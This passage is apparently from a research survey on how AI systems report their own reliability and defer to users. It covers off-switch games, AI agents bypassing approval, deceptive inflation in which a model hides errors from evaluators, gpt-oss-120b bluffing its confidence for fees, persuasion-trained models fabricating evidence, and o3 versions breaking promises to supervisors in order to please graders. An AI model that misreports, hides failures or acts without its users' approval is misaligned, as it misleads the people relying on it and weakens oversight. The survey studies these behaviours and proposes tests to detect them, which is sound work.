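The case for full disclosure assumes that people make good use of what they learn. If they don't, a designer who wants the best for them might tell them less. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who decided which applicants would repay their loans. Some saw no AI signal, some saw the AI's full risk score, and the others saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. Under their theory, the designer should use the 50% cut-off, at which a Bayesian relying on the AI alone would switch from denying the loan to approving it.

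Participants who saw the 50% signal were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the group with the full score. The coarse signal helped because specialists sometimes went against a moderately favourable score they should have followed. Merging such scores with the very favourable ones led more specialists to approve. When participants could choose, over half preferred a yes/no signal or no AI at all to the full score.

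Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that full disclosure worked best in their fact-checking experiment. Participants put less effort into looking for evidence themselves when the AI was confident, but this loss was too small to outweigh the value of the AI's estimate. They gave too little weight to the estimate, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, not because they distrusted the AI.

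The difference probably depended on whether people had useful information that the AI lacked. The loan specialists had none, so the best they could do was follow the AI, and a yes/no signal made that easier. The fact-checkers could add their own evidence, but they needed to know how sure the AI was to weigh its estimate against that evidence. Even for them, the three-level "stoplight" report worked about as well as full disclosure. Once the system decided the cases on which the AI was confident, withholding the AI's estimate on the rest made almost no difference.

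A disclosure rule that forced every interface to show raw probabilities could therefore leave some users worse off. But permission to simplify also suits an AI that gains from being relied on, since its own best report has only two levels, with a lower cutoff for "high" than the user would want. Suppose an AI's estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the user relies on an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. A designer who wants the best for her would label estimates of 80% or more "high", which gives her an average payoff of 0.82, the same as showing her the full estimate. An AI that gains from reliance would label everything from 60% up "high". Those estimates average 80%, which just meets her threshold, so she relies on 40% of answers instead of 20%, and her average payoff falls to 0.80.

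Both labels are calibrated, and they look the same on the screen. A regulator could tell them apart by asking for the lowest estimate that is labeled "high" and comparing it with a typical user's threshold. Letting users see the full estimate behind the label would also help those with unusual thresholds.

### Laws on accuracy claims

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 50 also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but it does not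 require them to say how reliable the AI is.

The accuracy duty requires disclosure of average accuracy, which can correct a deployer's mistaken prior belief and help in choosing among systems, as the labels did in the market experiment. It does not require a warning on a particular answer, even when information available to the system suggests the answer is wrong. It also allows the choice-of-test problem wherever providers can select the metric or the test data. Erlei and colleagues suggest that light but enforceable disclosure rules may help users more under the Act than complex, fully detailed reporting.

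In the United States, authorities have used general laws against deception, which Grossman contrasts with a duty to disclose. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission's complaint, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, and Workado's model was trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, forbids the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Even a measured accuracy figure can thus be misleading if it comes from the wrong kind of test.

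Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, but the company denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. This partly addresses the choice-of-test problem, because a hospital can judge a rate only if it knows what counted as a severe hallucination and who counted them.

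## Requiring the AI to defer to the user's decision

Under a rule of *deference*, the AI leaves the final decision to the user and carries it out. The analysis so far has assumed deference, since the user always chose whether to rely on an answer. But an AI agent may be able to file the expense claim or run the code without asking. If the AI in the running example could act without asking, it would use its own answer every time.

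Deference constrains the AI's actions, while the obedience constraint applies to its advice. An AI could meet the obedience constraint and then ignore the user's decision, or carry out every decision she makes after giving her worthless advice.

| Arrangement | AI's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | 1 | 0.60 |
| AI defers and calls every answer right, naive user | 1 | 0.60 |
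| AI defers and calls every answer right, Bayesian user | 0 | 0.80 |
| AI defers and commits to its best reporting rule, Bayesian user | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI defers and discloses everything | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Deference guarantees a Bayesian user at least 0.8, because she can always do the task herself. It does not help a naive user. It also gives the AI a new reason to mislead, because what the AI earns now depends on what the user's beliefs lead her to choose. Full disclosure therefore complements deference. With disclosure alone, the user would learn which answers were wrong, but the AI would use them anyway.

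A separate literature covers shutdown, where the user decides to stop the AI. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), an agent should shut down when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, should neither block nor force its activation, and should otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. An AI that rates the reliability of a wrong answer "high" doesn't tamper with the mechanism, but it makes the user less likely to use it.

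Some AIs would treat the user well without the rule. The AI with a mixed goal would use its right answers and leave the other tasks to her if its weight on reliance were below 4/9, but she cannot observe that weight.

### When the AI shares the user's goal

The standard argument for deference comes from the Off-Switch Game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an AI wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 2 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately gives an average value of 0.8. Waiting for approval gives 1.2, because the human knows her own preferences and stops the action when it is bad. In this game, an AI that serves a rational human never gains by avoiding the off switch.

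The human in that game knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The AI and the human still share one payoff, but each sees something the other doesn't. The AI can act, shut itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action.

In one example, the AI has code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

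| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI bypasses her on legacy code even though they share the same goal and she is perfectly rational, because legacy code does little harm on the wrong system, while her refusal on version 1.0 would forgo the payoff of 3.

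Garber and colleagues prove that if one party's information adds nothing to the other's, the better-informed party can make every decision without loss. The human is better informed in the original game, so the AI can always defer. In the running example, the AI is better informed and would never need to defer if it shared the user's goal.

Garber and colleagues argue that deference can matter even when bypassing the user raises her own payoff, because the payoff the AI maximises may not capture everything she cares about. The file example shows roughly when this caution is worthwhile. An AI paid per run would run all the code, giving the user an average payoff of 0.5. A rule that the AI must always wait gives her 1 whichever AI she has, which is 0.75 less than she would get from an AI that shares her goal and 0.5 more than from one paid per run. She should want the rule if she thinks the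 chance that the AI shares her goal is below 40%.

A truthful label on the code removes this trade-off. If the AI always waits and reports the code type, the user runs the code exactly when it works, and her payoff averages 2. Here, even an AI rewarded for each run has no reason to mislabel the code, because it doesn't know her version and either label gets the code run half the time. The AI in the running example does have a reason to mislead, because "high" always gets it more reliance than "low".

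### When more information means less deference

Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information does not always make the AI defer more, even if the AI defers fully to a user who knows everything it knows. In another version of the file example, the user has one of three equally likely operating systems and the AI sees one of two equally likely types of code.

| Value of running the code | Type A code | Type B code |
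|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version. She refuses everything on version 1 and approves everything on version 2, and the AI does best by waiting every time. The average payoff is 1.

If she can see the full version number, she also approves on version 1.1, where type B code works well. But she now makes the wrong decision about type A code on both older versions, approving it on version 1.1, where it loses 2, and refusing it on version 1.0, where it would gain 1. So the AI runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The average payoff rises to 1.33, but the AI defers in half of cases instead of all of them. If the AI still had to wait every time, her better information would raise the average payoff only to 1.17.

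Taking information away from the AI can have the same effect. In another example, an AI that can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" stops asking about cases with some bugs, because it would also have to ask about cases with many.

A communication channel can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI sees one of three signals and can send the user one of a limited number of messages. Two policies tie under their printed payoffs, so one payoff is raised by half in the table to break the tie. The three signals are also assumed to be equally likely there.

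| Messages available to the AI | Best average payoff | Share of cases in which the AI defers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (so it conveys nothing) | 7.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 9.88 | 67% |
| 3 | 10.38 | 100% |

Two of the three signals often call for opposite decisions from the user. With two messages, the AI can tell her which of these two it has seen, but it has no message left for the third signal, so it acts alone when it sees that one. With three messages, it can always tell her which signal it has seen, and it loses nothing by deferring. If the third signal is common enough, adding a third message takes the AI from almost never deferring to always deferring.

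These examples prove that such reversals can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they would arise in practice. Designers can still learn from them to give the AI enough bandwidth to report everything relevant before judging it by how often it asks. A "high" or "low" label may convey too little if the user has information of her own.

### Requests that carry information

When an AI asks for approval only in some cases, each request gives the user information, and deferring works only if she interprets that information correctly. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch problem to many steps, with an AI that learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information for both the AI and the user.

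In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the operator can't see this. A retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she thinks the chance of damage is 30%. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed. She would also approve if the robot asked and she treated the request as routine. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot, expecting her approval, fetches the item without asking, even when it knows the shelf is damaged. This happens although the robot and the operator share the same goal.

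If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, the operator stops the retrieval when it asks. The robot does not know how much she cares about accidents, and assumes a 50% chance that she would want to stop a dangerous retrieval. The shared understanding is then worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. However rare damaged shelves are, the robot should ask about one whenever the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%.

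Under a strict rule of deference, the robot would have to ask about every retrieval, so a request would no longer signal danger and the operator would approve them all. She would average 49 before any deduction for asking, the same as if the robot never asked. If the robot also reported truthfully which shelves were damaged, she would average 301.

Repetition can repair the failure, though with losses along the way. The operator may learn from accidents, since a damaged shelf causes a visible accident 90% of the time and a sound shelf never does. The robot can also keep asking whenever it sees damage, even though the operator ignores the first request, so that she understands the next one. Tong finds that asking in this way beats never asking when the chance that she would object is above about 13%, assuming payoffs in the next round count for 90% as much as payoffs now. The best policy over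 many rounds is still unknown.

Better information can also leave users worse off if they ignore what a request implies. In an example from Garber and colleagues, such a user's average payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when she gets better information of her own, because she becomes too cautious for the AI to make good use of its knowledge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise does not assume that the human is fully rational, and in its model the human holds the private information.

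### Changing what the user sees

An AI that must defer to the user can still influence the decision by altering the evidence the user sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI that shares the user's goal would ever do this. They call an action *observation-interfering* if it gives the user less information than another available action with the same effects on the world. They find three reasons for an aligned AI to take such an action.

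The AI may know something it cannot tell the user. For example, a user might ask for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The AI knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best option is to hide the incompatible ones. If two of the five available versions would work, a user choosing at random would succeed 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened list.

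This reason disappears if the AI has no private information, or if it can freely tell the user everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues also prove that some optimal policy never interferes when judged as a whole. For example, a user who knows that the AI hides incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. An auditor who looked at a single list would see missing entries, but would need to know the AI's rule to tell whether the omissions misled anyone. As with reliability reports, a user who knows the rule can form calibrated beliefs even when the AI interferes.

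An AI can also interfere with what a user observes in order to learn her preferences. Suppose it will later schedule many jobs and needs to know whether she prefers machines built around graphics chips or ordinary processors. If today's two machines both have ordinary processors, her choice won't reveal this. The AI can disguise one of them as a graphics machine and see which she picks. Being able to send her messages doesn't remove the AI's need for this trick, because she holds the missing information. The AI no longer needs it if both can send each other unlimited messages. A user who played optimally could also reveal her preference through an agreed code, such as choosing the first machine to mean "graphics", but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible.

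The last reason is human error, which applies even when neither side has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. Under their formula, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, which leads her to expect 4 from the better setting every time. A perfectly rational user would average 4 either way, so the AI would have no reason to withhold the manual. The argument resembles the case for coarse reliability reports, and a self-interested AI could misuse it in the same way.

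To measure how much a user loses when an AI hides products from her, Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products, with 30,000 trials for each setting. Each product's value is the sum of two random attributes between 0 and 1. The user sees only the first attribute, and the AI may see the second for some products. The AI cannot tell her what it sees, but it can hide products it thinks are poor. Hiding a product conveys the AI's opinion of it but also prevents her from seeing its first attribute.

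The trade-off can be worked out exactly for a user who always picks the best product she can see.

| Products hidden | Average value if the AI sees no second attributes | Average value if the AI sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An AI that knows nothing the user doesn't should show her every product. If it sees every second attribute, it should hide two or three products. Hiding four makes the choice for her, so her own knowledge goes unused. Sharing all the information would give a value of 1.48, which is higher than hiding any number of products would give.

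The simulations show the same pattern, and also that less careful users should see fewer options. If the AI sees two of the second attributes and the user chooses almost at random, hiding all but one product raises the user's average from 1.00 to about 1.21. Doing the same for a careful user would lower the average from 1.33 to 1.21. An AI that underestimates its user could therefore leave her worse off by taking the decision away from her, even if it means to help.

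### Feedback from people who see part of the work

An aligned AI often has good reason to reveal its failures. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an AI tries to install some software, with an even chance of success, and can choose whether to log errors. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. She would not run it without a log. The AI switches logging on because she then runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, which gains 0.5 on average.

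Training on human feedback can teach an AI to do the opposite of deferring to the user. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge an AI's work from partial evidence. They reward the AI based on what they believe happened, so training maximises how good its work looks to them.

In the main example, an AI has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can go on to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure makes it worse for the user and subtracts another 1. The log then shows only the driver, as it would if the AI had stopped there. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees such a log.

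| Situation | AI's policy | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Install and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| | Install and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −4.4 |

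In the first situation, the AI learns to hide its errors. If *r* is how much worse a hidden failure is than a logged one, hiding looks better than logging whenever suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% here. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the AI's score rises and so does the evaluator's overestimate of its work.

Greater suspicion can cause a different problem. In the second situation, the AI should stop after installing the driver, but stopping looks like a hidden failure, so it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to leave the errors visible. This is *overjustification*, in which the AI sacrifices real value so that the evaluator does not underestimate it.

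Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what evaluators see, such training can go wrong only by increasing average overestimation or reducing average underestimation. This is because apparent value minus true value always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. If training picks a policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse, this difference must have grown.

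Deference does not protect the evaluators here, because they already decide which work to reward and the AI never resists them. But they don't know the AI's policy. Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators knew the policy and updated correctly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. An evaluator who knew that the AI always hid its errors would read a log with only the driver as a certain failure, and would value the policy at its true 3.0. The Bayesian user is protected against exaggeration in the same way, but Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for evaluators.

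A more practical remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the evaluators could see. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests, while standard training found it in none. It failed in the first situation in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the feedback cannot rule out that the evaluators value suppression. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because that test had the same ambiguity.

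The method also requires knowing what each evaluator believes when she sees a given log. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. Lang and colleagues mention that developers could instead mix in some expensive evaluations that show all of the work, or evaluators could ask the AI about what they did not see. Asking helps only if the AI answers truthfully, and an AI trained on the evaluators' approval may have learned not to.

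## Testing a language model for strategic confidence reports

No one can tell from an AI's record of answers alone whether its overconfidence is honest error or misreporting. A tester can separate the two by holding the AI's knowledge fixed and changing what it gains from its reports:

1. Establish what the AI believes about its chance of success, either by telling it the true chance or by asking for its confidence when nothing depends on the reply.
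2. Give it a stake in being relied on, such as a fee for each task the user delegates.
3. Compare its reports with what it believes, looking separately at the tasks it expects to fail and those it expects to complete.
4. Work out what the difference costs a naive user and a Bayesian user.

If the prompt states the AI's true chance of being right, the AI can't misreport it out of ignorance. Asking the AI for its own estimate is closer to real use, but the tester has to assume that the estimate is sincere. Ideally, the test would compare two prompts that differ only in the AI's incentive. One would reward the AI when the user relies on it, and the other would reward it whether or not she does.

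### When the model knows its chance of success

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play the AI in the Confidence Game. In the prompt, they told the model whether its chance of success was 85% or 15% and asked it to report one of those two numbers. The model would earn 0.10 each time the user delegated, and they instructed it to maximise its total payoff over two tasks. They also described the user as Bayesian and told the model that it was a "strategic" agent of high ability and that such an agent's reports need not match the truth. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down its expected payoff from each one on this task and the next.

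The researchers used 25 combinations of the user's starting beliefs, with five levels of belief in the AI's honesty and five in its ability, each ranging from 10% to 90%. They also gave the first fee 5%, 25%, 45% or 65% of the total weight, with the rest on the second. In each of the resulting 100 situations, they showed the model an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. All but one of the 4,000 replies contained a valid report.

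The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks, although the prompt had just stated that it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, reporting them truthfully on 98.3% of easy tasks. It overstated its chances on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations, and on 90% of the hard tasks in the most extreme situation.

The table compares these bluffing rates with the equilibrium, separately for reputations that survive a failure (robust) and those that do not (fragile).

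| Hard tasks on which the model bluffed | First fee has 5% of the weight | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation, observed | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust reputation, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile reputation, observed | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile reputation, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too little trust, observed | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

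When its reputation was fragile, the model behaved much as the theory predicts as long as the second fee had more weight than the first. When the first fee had most of the weight, the model bluffed more often, though not always. Its bluffing increased in the same way when its reputation was robust, even though a failed bluff would have lost it nothing in that case.

The payoffs the model wrote down help explain this. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's average estimate of that probability was 68%. When the model had a hard task and a robust reputation, the next fee was also certain, but its estimate of what it would earn was only 44% of that fee. Its reports were consistent with these pessimistic estimates. In 95% of the 2,746 replies where its own figures favoured one report, it chose that report.

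This is good evidence of strategy. Random mistakes would have produced understatements as well as bluffs, and would not have followed the model's own payoff estimates so closely. But the prompt supplied the goal of earning fees and cast the model as a strategic agent. The experiment therefore shows that the model will misreport in pursuit of a goal it has been assigned, and leaves open whether it would have such a goal otherwise. The assigned role may also have mattered by itself. The last row of the table covers users who would never delegate in equilibrium, and the model still bluffed to them on 47% of hard tasks. (A user who knew how often this model actually bluffed would delegate in half of those situations, so not all of these bluffs were pointless.)

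### How the prompt changes the result

The 56% figure comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing. Arghal and colleagues ran the same 100 situations with several other prompts. When the prompt described the user as rational and asked only for a report, the model bluffed on 83% of hard tasks, and when it left out the description of the user, the rate was 86%. Telling the model to think through both the current fee and the next one, without writing the amounts down, resulted in a rate of 62%.

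The prompts also changed what the model responded to. When it only had to give a report, it bluffed more as the first fee gained weight, but hardly responded to the user's belief in its honesty. When it also had to predict whether the user would delegate, this pattern reversed. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single bluffing rate unless the tester also gives the prompt. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could use this sensitivity to increase misreporting through system prompts that users never see.

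One prompt produced errors that a careless tester could mistake for strategy. The prompt gave the payoffs but did not explain the user's objective, and the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth. The model therefore understated its chances on easy tasks to try to get them delegated. Changing the weights on the fees did not affect this behavior, but explaining the game better largely eliminated it. The researchers did not use that prompt to estimate a bluffing rate.

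A single sentence can change how a model acts on its confidence. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into models' reasoning just before they decided whether to answer or call a tool. Across nine open-weight models and two tasks, the median rate of tool use was 20.6 percentage points higher after the sentence of doubt. The changed decisions suited the models' actual abilities only about 2 points more often than random changes would have. A model's behaviour can therefore change substantially without any strategy or new knowledge of its own reliability, so the prompts in a test should differ only in the stake.

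### When the model has to judge for itself

Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it its chance of success. They asked each question both on its own, with a request for the model's confidence, and as the first task of the Confidence Game. The results below pool 1,088 such pairs, covering 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
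|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap of 0.096 under the plain prompt is most naturally read as honest error, since nothing in that prompt rewarded confidence. The gap doubled in the game, but almost two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher stated confidence, so the doubling overstates how much the model exaggerated. The researchers do not know why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the game prompt, lifted the limit on reply length or removed the instruction to reason.

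The loss of information matters more to a user. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell by half, so she could learn much less from the reports about which answers to rely on. The model also stopped using most of the scale. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 100%, and 94% were multiples of ten percentage points, compared with 10% under the plain prompt.

On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 60%, it reported 60% or more in the game 65% of the time. It had bluffed on 62% of hard tasks when given a similar prompt and a known chance of success, so the behaviour seems to carry over. Some of the increase may be chance, however, because the researchers selected these questions for their low first estimates, and a second estimate would probably have been higher on average even without a stake. Asking the plain question twice would measure this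 effect.

The mathematics results show that the model's confidence reports contained errors before the game and were probably partly strategic during it. These results are weaker evidence of strategy than those with a known chance, because the whole prompt changed between the two conditions, not just the stake.

### What the misreporting costs

Suppose the AI in the running example bluffs at the same rate, marking "high" all 60 right answers and 56% of the 40 wrong ones, or about 22. The naive user relies on all 82 and does the other 18 tasks herself, for an average payoff of 0.74. The Bayesian user works out that only 73% of the "high" answers are right, which is below her threshold of 0.8, so she does all 100 tasks herself and averages 0.80. Both users would average 0.92 with honest reports.

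The naive user therefore loses 0.18. She could recover 0.06 by learning the reporting rule, but no user could recover the other 0.12, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. A developer could start this test with about 100 wrong answers. The standard error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a bluffing rate of 56% from 37.5%, the highest rate at which this user would still act on a report of "high".

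Arghal and colleagues make the same calculation for their two-task game. They measure losses as a share of the *gains from delegation*, the amount by which an honest AI would raise the user's payoff above what she gets by working alone. Over all the situations, the naive user loses 68% of these gains to the measured bluffing. Scepticism could recover about 20 of those 68 percentage points for a user who knows the reporting rule and has correct beliefs about which kinds of AI she might face. Even she could not recover the other 48, which make up 71% of the loss.

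The unrecoverable share rises with trust, from 59% when the user gives the AI a 10% chance of being honest to 95% when she gives it a 90% chance. A user with good reason to trust the AI still does best to delegate after a "high" report, even if she knows the AI's rule for bluffing. Suppose half of all AIs are honest, half are able, and strategic ones bluff on 56% of hard tasks. Of 100 first tasks, 14 are then bluffs, and each leaves her 0.45 worse off than doing the task herself. Together, the bluffs take away half of her possible gain on first tasks. But tasks with "high" reports still succeed 70% of the time, which is above her 60% threshold for delegating.

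If every AI is strategic, the naive user's outcome depends on how many are able, meaning that they find 80% of tasks easy instead of 20%. She does better with AI than without it only if more than 64% are able. She loses 562% of the gains from delegation if none are able, which leaves her far worse off than working alone, and 36% if all are. If more than 73% are able, she does better than a user who knows the reporting rule but has the researchers' range of assumed beliefs about the AIs, because that user delegates too few of the tasks that an able AI could do.

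This accounting uses the model's observed reports only for the first task. For the second, the researchers assumed that a strategic AI would always bluff, as it does in equilibrium. About two-thirds of the naive user's loss comes from that second task. On the first task alone, she loses about 46% of the possible gains, and the break-even share of able AIs falls from 64% to about half. The researchers also assumed that low-ability AIs bluff as often as the able one they measured. In a smaller test with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told that its ability was low, so the accounting probably overstates the loss from less able AIs.

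### What the simulated user leaves out

These calculations use a formula to represent a user who applies Bayes' rule exactly, cannot check an answer before relying on it, and has no hunch of her own about whether a task is hard. Biswas and colleagues found that people update more slowly than this, but people can also notice a suspicious answer. The experiments cannot show which of these differences matters more, or how the model would behave after real users had caught it bluffing. They also cover only one model. A more capable model might estimate the user's behaviour more accurately and so bluff more, or its training might make it refuse the strategic role.

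*Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that tested the user's side with 180 people. The paper treats an interface as a repeated game in which the AI's uncertainty signals and the consequences of accepting or verifying its outputs shape how people come to rely on it. In the pilot, this design increased verification and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong outputs. That is encouraging because the simulated user cannot check answers. But the AI in the paper's model follows a fixed signalling rule, so the pilot provides no evidence of strategy or error by an AI. It also does not show whether people would keep verifying if the AI adapted its signals to avoid being checked.

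Researchers can also have a second language model play the user. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, did this to measure and train persuasive ability in a setting based on Bayesian persuasion. They asked 45 people to review 149 conversations and concluded that the receiving model's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. Training made even a small sender model much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other receiving models. However, these results do not separate strategy from error in confidence reports, because the topics were matters of opinion and the sender's reward did not depend on the truth. The setting also departs from Bayesian persuasion because the sender is given the true state before it writes its message, and nothing binds it to a messaging rule that the receiver knows.

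### Training for persuasion

The stake came from the prompt in Arghal and colleagues' experiments, but it can also come from training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Central Criminal Court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

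When the juror started with a 10% belief in conviction, 100 steps of training raised the average change in that belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. They also increased in two settings outside the training, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

The juror in this experiment was far from Bayesian. A Bayesian juror with a correct prior of 10% would still have an average belief of 10% after hearing a prosecutor whose methods she understood, but this juror's average belief rose to about 96%. Training against such a receiver rewards the sender for exploiting a naive user.

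To test whether the models knew their claims were false, the researchers extracted fabricated claims and asked the models whether the evidence supported them. The models recognised some as false, which points to deception, and accepted others as true, which points to error. As training went on, they became worse at recognising the same fabrications. They also made more mistakes when judging a claim mid-trial than when asked about it separately.

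So this experiment shows both strategy and error, which suggests that rewarding persuasion can produce error as well as deception. The test could miss this kind of error. If training has damaged a model's judgement of its own claims, its confidence will already be inflated without a stake, and adding one may change little. A developer should therefore also compare the model with a version from before that training.

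When Wei and colleagues trained the models to detect fabrications as well as to persuade, detection became nearly perfect, but this better self-knowledge hardly changed the average number of misaligned strategies per case. These strategies include fabrication, coercion and misrepresentation. Penalizing them directly cut their number by more than half but also limited the gains in persuasion, with the juror's change in belief growing by only about a quarter during training.

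### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn to pursue whatever its training process rewards, even if the developers intended something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy favors completing tasks over honesty more than the second does, the model is giving the grader's preferences more weight than the leadership's.

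They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish a coding task. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

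The same trend appeared in harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership more often as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

This is the clearest evidence of strategy among the studies of training, because the model's behaviour changed to match when the researchers changed its belief about what was rewarded. The late version often stated this choice explicitly in its reasoning. The versions tested were not finished products, and the experiment did not measure confidence reports, so its link to reliability reports is indirect. A model that pursues its grader's approval would have a reason to inflate its stated confidence if it believed the grader scored confident answers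 higher, as some reward models do.

The method could also improve the test for strategic reports. A model that reads about a fee in its prompt may realise that it is being tested and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A tester could instead teach the model about the stake through training documents. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward high confidence while users want accurate reports, and the other would learn that graders reward accurate reports while users want high confidence. If the first copy stated higher confidence on the same questions, honest error would be unlikely to explain the difference.

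The test should describe the users' preference as well as the grader's. When the researchers planted only one party's preference, models tended to infer that others shared it. A model that learned only that graders like confident answers might conclude that users like them too, and a change in its reports could then be an attempt to help users.

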